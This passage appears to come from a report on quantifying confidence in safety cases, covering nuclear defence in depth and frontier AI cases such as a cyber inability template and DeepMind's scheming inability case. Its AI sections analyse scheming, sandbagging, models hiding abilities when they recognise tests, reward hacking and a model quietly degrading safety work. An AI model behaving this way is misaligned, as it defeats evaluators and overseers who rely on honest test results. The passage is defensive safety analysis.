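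The reply is strongest on the list of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the list's completeness as a sideclaim and multiply the other confidence figures by confidence in it. Multiplying is reasonable here because the whole argument relies on the list. With the other figures unchanged, 99.9% confidence that the list is complete gives 89.9% confidence in safety, and 0.1% gives less than 0.1%.

None of this shows that the inputs are right. An argument can be perfectly logical and still contain a 95% that should have been 70%. Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to test a method:

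- Give the same argument to several analysts and see whether their results agree.
- Have people write different acceptable arguments for the same system and see whether the method gives them similar scores.
- Compare past scores with later accidents and incidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't report any trials of this kind for their own method. Graydon and Holloway found an experiment for only one of the twelve methods. Its inventors had 31 master's students judge steps of an argument on a five-point scale. When students judged the same step twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.7 to 1.1 points, so they matched the students' answers about as closely as the students' repeated answers matched each other. This is encouraging, but the inventors tuned and tested the method on the same data, and the students' judgements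 may themselves be wrong.

### Separating ignorance from doubt

An assessor who reports 50% confidence may have strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Dempster–Shafer theory, the main rival to ordinary probability in this field, distinguishes these cases by letting an assessor commit some belief to a claim and some to its negation, and leave the rest uncommitted. If the assessor commits 0.6 to the claim and 0.1 to its negation, the remaining 0.3 is uncertainty. The claim's belief is then 0.6, and its plausibility is 0.9, which is one minus the belief in its negation.

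This is attractive for safety cases, where evidence is often missing. But the original rule for combining sources assumes that they are independent, discards the combinations in which they contradict each other, and rescales what is left. Lotfi Zadeh gave a well-known example of how this can go wrong. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure it is concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the rule assigns it 100% belief.

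Theorists have since proposed many other rules. Bloomfield and Rushby see the number of rules as a sign that the matter is unsettled, and they prefer ordinary probability for arguments that have already passed a logical check.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a related system called subjective logic. Their aim is to give every element and link in an argument diagram a precise mathematical meaning, so that a computer can carry belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the evidence to the top claim. With $r$ pieces of evidence for a claim and $s$ against it, the starting values are

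$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Ten pieces of evidence in favour and none against give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Each link from a premise to a conclusion also needs two judgements about the conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if it is false. In one example, a true premise gives 0.95 belief in the conclusion. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, and the other 0.14 is uncertainty from the links.

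In the same example, a false premise makes the conclusion certainly false. Herd and colleagues chose this to be conservative, and Bloomfield and Littlewood made the same choice for a leg with a false assumption. An assessor who keeps uncertainty separate must still decide what follows when a premise or assumption is false.

Several of the operations still assume that pieces of evidence are independent. Herd and colleagues say this is often untrue in practice, for example when several measurements use the same dataset. They also note that larger arguments need more judgements, but mostly leave it to others to work out how to obtain them.

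### How much work is it?

In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate how long it would take to assess confidence in an argument with about 350 elements, close to the average size of six published cases. A Bayesian network method would take about 14 hours and a Dempster–Shafer method 26 hours. Their own method, Certus, which lets assessors use verbal levels of belief, would take 13 hours.

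A couple of working days is little time to spend on a nuclear plant or an aircraft. But Diemert and Weber chose the timings by intuition, including the five minutes they allow for each judgement about a piece of evidence. With 132 pieces of evidence, these judgements take up 11 of the 14 hours estimated for the Bayesian method.

Five minutes per judgement is not enough for the kind of elicitation described above. At an hour each, which is still quick for a panel of experts, the judgements would take about 135 hours of each expert's time. The methods seem to take little time mainly because the estimate assumes quick answers to the questions that are hardest to answer well.

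### What practitioners do instead

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

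The interviewers recruited people from their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold more widely, but the reasons people gave are more informative. Some practitioners doubted that the methods worked, and some thought a baseless figure was worse than none, because managers who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too. Another did not expect to be able to defend a figure like 86% to a regulator. Ten had trouble interpreting the results, such as judging whether 0.82 is enough to deploy a system.

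The one enthusiast found that experts give more useful answers when they have an initial figure to react to, even an arbitrary one. This may well make elicitation easier, but it also risks anchoring the experts' estimates to an arbitrary figure.

Practitioners' doubts and plausible examples don't establish whether the numbers are right. One participant also thought that engineers already put too much faith in the alternative, peer review.

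Some alternatives to numerical methods are more systematic than a general review. One is to write a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe each step of the main safety argument. For the reactor's testing leg, the main argument would go from 4,603 tests without a failure to the claim about the pfd. The confidence argument would cover how the engineers chose the test demands and why those demands resemble real ones. This doesn't quantify the doubt about representativeness, but it gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge.

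Another rival is eliminative argumentation, in which people list reasons a claim might be false, called defeaters, and try to remove them one by one. Twelve of the 19 practitioners had used defeaters. One said that a first attempt found about 25 problems that earlier safety cases for the same product had missed, and that about half were hard to fix. These figures are only one person's recollection. Still, finding and fixing a fault makes a system safer, which calculating a confidence figure does not do by itself.

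The method scores a case as $x|y$, where $x$ is the number of doubts removed and $y$ is the number identified. A case with 18 of its 20 doubts removed scores $18|20$. This score is called a "Baconian probability", but it does not mean a 90% probability. It is the same whether the two remaining doubts are trivial or fatal. Splitting one doubt into five changes the score without changing the system, much as merging hazards did in Graydon and Holloway's example. The method also has no rule for when to stop looking for more doubts.

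The list of doubtful assumptions is more useful than the confidence score. Beauchemin and Staley (2026) make a similar point about physics in *Uncertainty*, using the history of measurements of the speed of light. They argue that investigating what might be wrong with a measurement is valuable even if it never produces an error bar.

An assessor could still attach probabilities to the doubts that remain. Five of the six published cases that Diemert and Weber used report the number of unresolved doubts, which averages 20. At an hour of careful elicitation each, these would take 20 hours, compared with 132 hours for all the evidence in Diemert and Weber's typical argument. The probabilities would not cover doubts that a case's authors had wrongly dismissed or never thought of, so the assessor would have to allow for those separately.

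## What happens when the method is applied to frontier AI?

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's methods to part of a safety case for frontier AI. They started from a published template for arguing that an AI system can't cause a particular harm (an inability argument), in this case through cyberattacks. The main alternatives are to argue that the system could cause the harm but safeguards prevent it (a control argument), or that it could cause the harm but won't (a trustworthiness argument).

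The template's top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim covers conventional attacks and the other novel ones. Developers can test whether a model helps with known kinds of attack, but not with kinds that nobody has thought of. The template therefore relies on detecting new attacks after deployment and responding in time.

### Seven days to switch off a model

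Barrett and colleagues filled in the second subclaim with invented details. Suppose that no novel attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of losses in the week after its detection. A developer that could always detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days might then argue that losses would stay below $1 billion.

The seven days consist of one for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for taking the system offline. Each step has its own evidence and a sideclaim about whether that evidence is good enough:

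| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The AI goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Barrett and colleagues assumed these percentages for illustration rather than estimating them for a real developer. In the last row, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the sideclaim is that the test resembled real conditions. The reactor's testing leg relied on the same kind of assumption. Even if staff show in a rehearsal that they know how to switch the system off, executives might not let them do so while customers are paying for it.

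Multiplying the three products gives 21.8%. Barrett and colleagues also include 80% confidence in a further sideclaim, that each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, which lowers the result to 17.4%. The sum-of-doubts rule gives zero, because the doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% already add up to more than 100%.

Bloomfield and Rushby later pointed out that each of the three steps in this example relies on the ones before it, so the chain rule applies. On their reading, the subclaims are already worded conditionally, so 21.8% is the exact result for the three steps rather than an approximation that assumes independence.

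That holds only if whoever supplies the percentages has also treated each one as conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Barrett and colleagues note that the same budget, staff and research may support all three steps. If a developer has just detected a novel attack within a day, its safety team is probably competent, and confidence in the next two steps should rise. With no assumption about dependence, the Fréchet bounds allow anything from zero to 48%. A shared cause of failure would raise the figure, since every step has to succeed.

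The calculated confidence of 22% understates confidence in the seven-day claim, because it counts some cases as failures even though the developer could still meet the limit. For example, a developer who took two days to detect an attack and two to revise the safety case would miss the first deadline but still have three days to switch the system off. Nor is the remaining 78% the chance of disaster, since missing the seven-day limit would do no harm unless a serious novel attack were under way. A fall-back claim, such as being able to take the system offline within a month, could cover some of the cases in which the main claim fails.

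### What 95% confidence would take

With the three pieces of evidence, their three sideclaims and the sideclaim about delays, the example has seven elements. Barrett and colleagues calculated how good each would have to be for 95% confidence overall. If all seven are equally strong, the product rule requires

$$p^7 = 0.95, \qquad p \approx 0.993,$$

and the sum of doubts gives almost the same answer. They think 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for any of these elements, and that even 95% overall could be too low for a high-risk system.

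Each element needs more confidence as the argument grows. In a case with 350 elements, which Diemert and Weber treated as a typical size, each would need about 99.985% confidence if all were necessary and independent. Writing down another doubtful premise would make the argument more thorough but lower its score. Barrett and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method.

They found the numbers more useful for comparing possible improvements. In their example, one defeater is that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and the other is that decision-makers may ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure to keep the system running. Refuting the first would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%. By the same arithmetic, refuting both would give about 28%. The developer should probably look at the monitoring first, but even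 refuting both would leave the claim poorly supported.

To rank defeaters, Barrett and colleagues add each gain in confidence to the judged probability that the defeater is right, then divide by the judged effort needed to investigate it. This gives 1.38 for the defeater about monitoring and 0.85 for the one about shutdown. The gains, 0.08 and 0.03, are small compared with the probabilities, 0.75 and 0.65. Leaving the gains out gives 1.25 and 0.81, so in this example the confidence calculation has almost no influence on the ranking.

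A second leg could also strengthen the monitoring. Barrett and colleagues suggest watching discussions on the dark web and, separately, collecting reports from companies' security centres. If each source alone gave 60% confidence and the two were independent, together they would give 84%, raising overall confidence from 17% to 24%. If both missed the same attacks, the second source would add no confidence. A skilled group trying to avoid detection might well hide from both.

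Some doubt about monitoring will always remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby's method requires a developer to assess the risk posed by that doubt before accepting it. That risk is hard to assess because monitoring is meant to catch attacks whose nature is unknown. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that the safety argument depends less on foreseeing every attack.

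They conclude that the absolute figures shouldn't be trusted and that the method is better suited to comparisons and "what if" questions, a view Bloomfield and Rushby share. They suggest that a realistic aim may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks. They leave two possible improvements for later work: supporting a claim with several diverse legs, and putting the probability inside the claim, such as "the chance of losses above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage".

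### Fifty copies of one forecaster

Barrett and colleagues used their Delphi panel of language models to make the inputs less subjective. The panel estimated how likely eight defeaters of the original template were to be right. It did not produce the percentages in the seven-day example.

The panel had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which shared 40 roles such as economist or futurist. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed less between rounds.

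The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. On these questions it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans often had months of extra news. They then ran it ten times on each defeater:

| Defeater | Average probability that it is right |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
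| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut systems down | 67% |
| Evaluators bias tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning (further training) | 19% |

The chance that none of the eight is right is at most 27%, because the first alone has a 73% chance of being right. If the eight were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect more work on the template to deal with most of these problems, so the figures apply to an unfinished argument.

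The figures themselves are open to doubt, because good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which events to worry about. The panel gave less extreme answers than the human forecasters, which helped its calibration. It put seven of the eight defeaters between 62% and 73%, a range too narrow to give a developer much help in deciding which problem to fix first.

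Results varied by only four to seven percentage points between runs, so the procedure is repeatable. But 50 copies of one model share the same training data, and giving them different job titles doesn't make their errors independent. A panel of newer models from several companies would probably forecast better, though the correlated errors described earlier would still limit how much its agreement proves.

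### Google DeepMind's case against scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

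DeepMind starts with a theory that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and of its situation. DeepMind then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If the theory is right, lacking either ability is enough, so the two sets of tests act as two legs. With 90% confidence in each leg and independent errors, confidence that the model lacks at least one ability would be 99%. These figures are invented, because DeepMind gives none. But both legs depend on the theory, so an assessor with 80% confidence in it could claim only about 79% overall from this argument, and better tests could not raise that above 80%.

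The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the theory and cite two failures. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million erroneous orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure involved stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example because the reviewers defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both failures were also accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through, but not how often someone could get one through on purpose.

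DeepMind had relied on the opposite premise, that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm. It said it supported this with threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

They then judged how strongly the test results supported each claim, using five verbal categories from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Support from the tests |
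|---|---|
| The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviours that the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

As with the confirmation measures described earlier, "weak" support is compatible with high confidence if an assessor already had good reason to think the model incapable.

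The reviewers decided against giving likelihood ratios because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The most important reason was that the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use. The two people who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

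DeepMind lists some defeaters itself but says the case should still hold in the near future. It doesn't state how large the remaining risk is or explain why that risk is acceptable. The reviewers also found no definition of severe harm and no clear account of what "internal deployment" covers at a company with about 185,000 employees. Anyone who wanted to put a confidence figure on the claim would first have to decide what these terms mean.

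The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. They held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They had little contact with the company beyond a clarification at the start and a chance for it to comment on a draft. They praise DeepMind for publishing the case and think the gaps in it reflect the state of the field.

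Other companies would also need figures like these. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* considers a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its safety-critical code. Such a company could base its own safety case on one for the underlying model, but the paper reports that frontier developers don't currently provide safety cases for this purpose.

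### Testing a finished system

AI researchers justify using safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues make the broader objection that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

Feakins and colleagues argue that the main omission from safety cases for AI is everything that happens before testing. An airliner is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests are only one step in showing this. AI developers tend to argue that a system is safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour at the end and didn't find any. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. It might explain, for instance, how developers changed the training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and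 biological weapons.

They also criticize the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it gives no argument linking the evidence to the claim that novel attacks pose no risk. The seven-day example partly fixes this by supplying the missing steps. The resulting low confidence suggests that the omission had hidden a good deal of doubt.

Feakins and colleagues mostly criticize early templates and sketches, and they acknowledge that some of these briefly mention development. They don't estimate how much confidence evidence from development would add, but the two legs that Britain's nuclear regulator requires give a reason to expect some benefit. A case made up only of tests on a finished model has nothing like the first leg, production excellence. The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly argued in one of their counter-arguments that testing a product can't justify deployment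 without evidence about the process and organisation behind it.

Evidence about a model's development could also fail for different reasons than test evidence does. A model that behaves well only when tested can mislead its testers, but that behavior doesn't change the records of its training data.

### What could defeat several legs at once?

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems with seven conditions under which they can fail. They count a condition against a technique if it gives that technique a non-negligible chance of failing. Their comparison can show a developer that two techniques share a weakness, but it doesn't supply the common-cause term, which also requires the probability that the condition occurs. The same problem arises for the legs of a safety case.

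A capable model could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers of DeepMind's case point out that it doesn't prove this didn't happen. Sandbagging would affect any leg that relies on a model failing at dangerous tasks. A model that recognises tests could also behave unusually well when its trustworthiness is tested.

Let $h$ be the probability that a model with the dangerous abilities would hide them during testing. Such a model produces reassuring results with a probability of at least $h$, so

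$$\frac{P(\text{reassuring results} \mid \text{abilities absent})}{P(\text{reassuring results} \mid \text{abilities present})} \leq \frac{1}{h}.$$

This caps the factor by which the results can raise the odds that the abilities are absent, so confidence can't go above these values however many tests the developer runs:

| Chance that a capable model hides its abilities ($h$) | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 90% |
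|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.9% |

A second set of tests helps only if a model that hides in the first might not hide in the second. Suppose $h$ is 10% for each of DeepMind's two sets and the assessor starts with 50% doubt. The two sets together could reduce the doubt to 1% if hiding in one were independent of hiding in the other, but the doubt stays at 9% or more if a model that hides does so in both.

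The second possibility seems more plausible here. Under DeepMind's theory, a dangerous model would have situational awareness, which it could use to recognise a test. The argument is also specifically about misaligned models, which might have a motive to hide. So the situational-awareness tests are least reliable for the models that are most important to catch, and those models could also produce misleading results on the stealth tests.

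The nearest thing to a published probability is the 19% that the panel of language models produced for the defeater about models scheming and bypassing fine-tuning. It would be a poor choice for $h$ because it concerns a related problem in a different safety case and comes from copies of one small model.

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way could learn to do whatever earns high scores, even when its users or developers want something else.

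This threatens a trustworthiness leg most directly, because a model that aims for high scores will behave well when it expects to be graded. The same habit could weaken a control leg if another AI grades the model's work in deployment. An inability leg may be less exposed, because such a model should normally try hard on a test of its abilities, unless it concludes that the grader would prefer it to fail. The panel of language models rated eight other defeaters but not this one, so its figures can't be used to estimate how likely this one is.

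DeepMind's safety case, according to its reviewers, raises concerns about threats from using the model in AI research and safety work. For example, a model might do safety work badly without telling anyone.

Relying on the same AI model can affect every kind of leg. If a developer uses one model to write the stealth tests, analyse the situational-awareness results and check the monitoring software, poor work by that model could weaken all three. Using separate human teams would offer little protection if they all delegated to the same model.

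The panel of language models didn't rate this cause either. Even a reliable figure for how often a model underperforms would not give the probability that a safety claim is false, because a leg might hold after losing a third of its tests or fail after losing just one.

Human reviewers could catch some of these problems, but the paper on understanding warns that AI-generated safety documents can seem coherent even when nobody involved really understands the system. Tight deadlines make this worse. The paper gives no probability for this failure, which could affect any leg that depends on human review.

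Two of the defeaters that the language models rated have an obvious common cause. A company that badly wants to release a product may pressure its evaluators, which would damage an inability leg, and may later be reluctant to shut the product down, which would damage the leg that relies on a quick response to novel attacks.

The panel gave these defeaters probabilities of 66% and 67%, but Barrett and colleagues didn't ask it how likely both were to be true. If the defeaters were independent, that probability would be 44%. The Fréchet bounds allow anything from 33% to 66%, and a shared commercial motive would move the probability towards the top of that range.

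DeepMind's two legs could both be right on the day of testing and wrong a few months later. According to the 2026 review, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. But situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so developers are trying to improve them, and one successful training run could weaken both legs. The reviewers ask for an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, but neither they nor DeepMind estimate the probability that the case will become invalid before the next round of tests.

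An earlier model could also leave weaknesses that a later one could exploit. The reviewers describe "precursor pathways", in which a deployed model damages the company's safety systems, or staff rely on it so heavily that those systems decay. Such damage could affect monitoring, human oversight and the software that runs the tests, and a safety case that examined only the new model would miss it.

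## What do the numbers change, compared with qualitative defence in depth?

Nuclear engineers relied on layers of protection long before anyone calculated confidence in a safety case. Most of that practice doesn't require estimating how likely the layers are to fail together. Its defenders can call this a strength, because such estimates are largely guesswork.

### Five levels of defence

The standard account is in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group of safety experts. It arranges a plant's protections in five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails:

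| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the design allows for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Additional equipment, accident management |
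| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the site |

Designers choose a set of accidents and make sure the plant can withstand each, without explicitly considering probabilities. The IAEA group's reason is that common-cause effects, software reliability and safety culture are all hard to assess with probabilities, so the design has to limit their influence.

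Independent levels also make the remaining numbers easier to check. If the target is a 1 in a million chance of failure, an operator with a single protection has to demonstrate that figure directly. With three independent levels, each needs only 1 in 100, which ordinary failure records can confirm.

The group adds a rule that no calculation can override: having several levels doesn't justify running the plant with one of them missing.

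All of this depends on the levels being independent, which a plant may aim for but not achieve. A fire, flood or earthquake can damage several levels at once. The group also lists conservatism, quality assurance and safety culture as prerequisites for every level, so a poor safety culture could weaken all five levels.

The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), a supplement on small modular reactors, keeps the five levels as its starting point but concludes from experience since 1996 that the levels need to be more independent. For example, several small reactors on one site might share a control room, and a single flood might disable more than one of them.

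It is also hard to tell when a plant has enough defence in depth. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) helps reviewers look for gaps by listing what could threaten each safety function and how. But a plant could have a defence against every threat on the list and still lose several of those defences to one cause. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an internal group at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that defence in depth is hard to define rigidly because it is a philosophy.

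### Assume that the failure happens

US engineers developed a sharper test when reactors began to use software. In older analogue systems, shared failures usually came from slow processes such as corrosion. Wyman and Johnson note in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that hardware failures from a shared cause often occur at different times. Identical programs, however, can all fail at the same moment.

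Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, set out the test for the NRC in 1994. The analyst works through these steps:

1. Divide the protection system into blocks, such as computers or networks, so that a fault inside one block won't spread to the others.
2. Decide which blocks are so alike that one cause could disable them all.
3. Assume that all the blocks in one such group fail together and send out the most harmful signals that are credible.
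4. Combine this failure with each disturbance and accident in the plant's safety analysis, and calculate how the plant would respond under realistic assumptions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next group of blocks.

For disturbances that engineers expect during the plant's life, the radiation dose must stay below 10% of the regulatory limit and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the dose may reach the full limit, but the containment building must hold as well. If the plant fails the test, the designers either add a different kind of protection or justify leaving the weakness in place.

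The analyst doesn't have to imagine a particular bug or estimate its probability. Preckshot considers it impossible to list every software error, and unnecessary because many errors produce the same outputs. Even if the analyst is far too optimistic about the software, the analysis will still show what happens when it fails.

The test also covers consequences, which a confidence figure, such as a 2% doubt about the software's pfd, doesn't measure. The NRC's current guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), asks them to consider equipment that starts when it isn't needed. If emergency cooling starts only partially while the control room display shows success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if it hadn't started at all.

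Step 2 still depends on a judgement about probability. Preckshot treats blocks as identical unless the likelihood of a shared failure is "acceptably low". In effect, the analyst gives a shared failure a probability of 1 if the blocks are alike and 0 if they are different. If the analyst wrongly judges blocks to be different, the analysis leaves out a failure they could share.

The judgement is easy to get wrong. Preckshot warns that two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels, and that two different programs may both fail because they share an operating system.

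### Regulators use both

Since 2023, the NRC has also accepted arguments based on risk. An applicant can assume that the shared failure is certain and calculate how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. The NRC treats the failure as not significant if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than 1 in a million per year and the frequency of large early releases of radiation by less than 1 in 10 million per year.

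Suppose a plant needs its digital protection system once in 100 years, and its other protections would fail to prevent core damage on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions. If the digital system always fails, the core damage frequency rises by 1 in 100,000 per year, which is ten times the limit. If the applicant gives the shared failure a probability of 1 in 20, the same plant meets the limit. The NRC allows probabilities below 1, but the applicant must show that the plant would still have adequate defence in depth.

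Applicants can also use tests to rule out a shared failure, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is feasible only for simple devices. The 4,603 failure-free tests in the earlier reactor example would fall far short of that.

The US nuclear industry has argued for a more lenient approach. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021) proposed that software with a good enough safety case should be exempt from the assumption of shared failure. Its main evidence was a review in which researchers found no sign of a common-cause software failure in software platforms that had run for over 1.6 billion hours.

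If those hours were representative, they would support a rate below about 2 per billion hours with 95% confidence. But the Nuclear Energy Institute extrapolated from the platforms to the application software that runs on them. Engineers write that software for a particular purpose, and a mistake about the plant's needs would appear there. The Institute also accepted that no method can guarantee complete and correct requirements. The exemption would in effect change the probability of a shared software failure from 1 to 0, when the evidence justifies only some value in between.

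Britain's regulator, ONR, sets numerical claim limits but wants operators to justify software mainly by deterministic methods, with statistical testing and other quantitative methods in support. Its guide also cites a European rule that applies when nobody has enough evidence for a number. If an operator can't demonstrate a computer system's integrity with high confidence, the rule requires the plant to have a different means of protection.

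### One case, assessed both ways

The following example shows what numbers can add to such rules. All its figures are invented.

An operator claims that its shutdown software has a pfd below 1 in 1,000, and offers three legs. Any one of them would be enough to support the claim if it were sound:

- a proof that the program meets its specification, with 5% doubt
- statistical tests, with 10% doubt
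- an analysis of the code by an independent team, with 20% doubt.

Doubt about a leg here means the chance that it is unsound. As in Bloomfield and Littlewood's calculations, the claim counts as false if every leg is unsound.

A reviewer who counts layers would record three diverse ones, with different methods and different people. If their errors are independent, the joint doubt is

$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.001,$$

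or 0.1%.

Now suppose that the proof, the tests and the code analysis all rely on the same requirements document to define correct behaviour, and that there is a 2% chance the document omits a situation in which the reactor must shut down. Such an omission would make all three legs unsound.

This 2% is already part of each leg's doubt, so it has to come out before the remaining doubts can be multiplied. If $s$ is the shared doubt and $d$ is a leg's total doubt, the leg's doubt when the document is right is $(d-s)/(1-s)$:

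| Leg | Total doubt | Doubt if the document is right |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 5% | 0.03 / 0.98 = 3.06% |
| Tests | 10% | 0.08 / 0.98 = 8.16% |
| Code analysis | 20% | 0.18 / 0.98 = 18.37% |

If the remaining errors are independent, the joint doubt is

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0306 \times 0.0816 \times 0.1837 \approx 0.0204.$$

This is 2.04%, about 20 times the figure for independent legs, and almost all of it comes from the document.

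A reviewer who applied the US test to the argument would find the same weakness without any arithmetic, by assuming that the document is wrong and asking which legs are left. The numbers are more useful for comparing remedies:

| Change to the case | Joint doubt |
|---|---|
| None | 2.04% |
| Halve the doubt about the code analysis, from 20% to 10% | 2.02% |
| Add a fourth leg with 10% doubt that uses the same document | 2.00% |
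| Halve the shared doubt, from 2% to 1%, with each leg's total doubt unchanged | 1.07% |
| Add a fourth leg with 50% doubt that is independent of the document and the other legs | 1.02% |

A fourth leg that relied on the same document would reduce the joint doubt by less than 0.05 percentage points, even if it had no other weaknesses. A separate leg with a 50% chance of being unsound would halve the joint doubt. Such a leg might be a short record of real operation at a similar plant, where a missing requirement could show up as a failure.

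This bears on a trade-off that Preckshot describes but doesn't quantify. An organisation with little nuclear experience may bring diversity, but also many basic errors. In this example, even quite a poor leg is worth having if its errors really are separate.

### Would a limit on each leg do the same job?

A regulator might try to guard against shared errors by limiting how much any one leg can count. Suppose the rule is that no leg may be credited with less than 10% doubt. Only the proof changes, from 5% to 10%, and the product for independent legs becomes

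$$0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.002.$$

This is 0.2%, still only a tenth of the joint doubt with the shared document.

For the product of three legs' doubts to reach 2%, the rule would have to set each leg's doubt at 27% or more. With four legs, the minimum would be about 38%, because each extra leg lowers the product. A fixed limit on single legs therefore can't replace a common-cause term. The British claim limits would have the same gap if ONR didn't also restrict how operators combine systems.

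A limit on the combined figure works better. The regulator could require a joint doubt of at least 2% for any set of legs that rely on the same requirements document, however many legs there are, though someone would still have to choose the 2%.

### Which conclusions survive different inputs?

The shared doubt is the hardest figure to estimate and the one that matters most. It can't be more than 5% here, because it is part of the proof's 5% doubt:

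| Shared doubt | Joint doubt | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | the same |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 2 times |
| 0.5% | 0.58% | 6 times |
| 1% | 1.07% | 11 times |
| 2% | 2.04% | 20 times |
| 5% | 5.00% | 50 times |

A shared doubt of 0.1% doubles the combined doubt. A shared cause generally starts to dominate when its probability is about as large as the product of the legs' separate doubts.

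The doubts about the individual legs matter much less. If all three double while the shared doubt stays at 2%, the joint doubt rises from 2.04% to 2.57%. If all three halve, it falls to 2.00%. The corresponding figures for independent legs are 0.8% and 0.0125%. The factor of 20 therefore depends on the chosen inputs, and it could be anywhere from 3 to 160. But in all these cases, the document accounts for most of the joint doubt.

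If the claim were false in only a tenth of the cases where all the legs are unsound, both figures would fall tenfold and their ratio would stay the same. If that reduction applied only to errors in the document, the joint doubt would be 0.24%, still more than twice the figure under independence.

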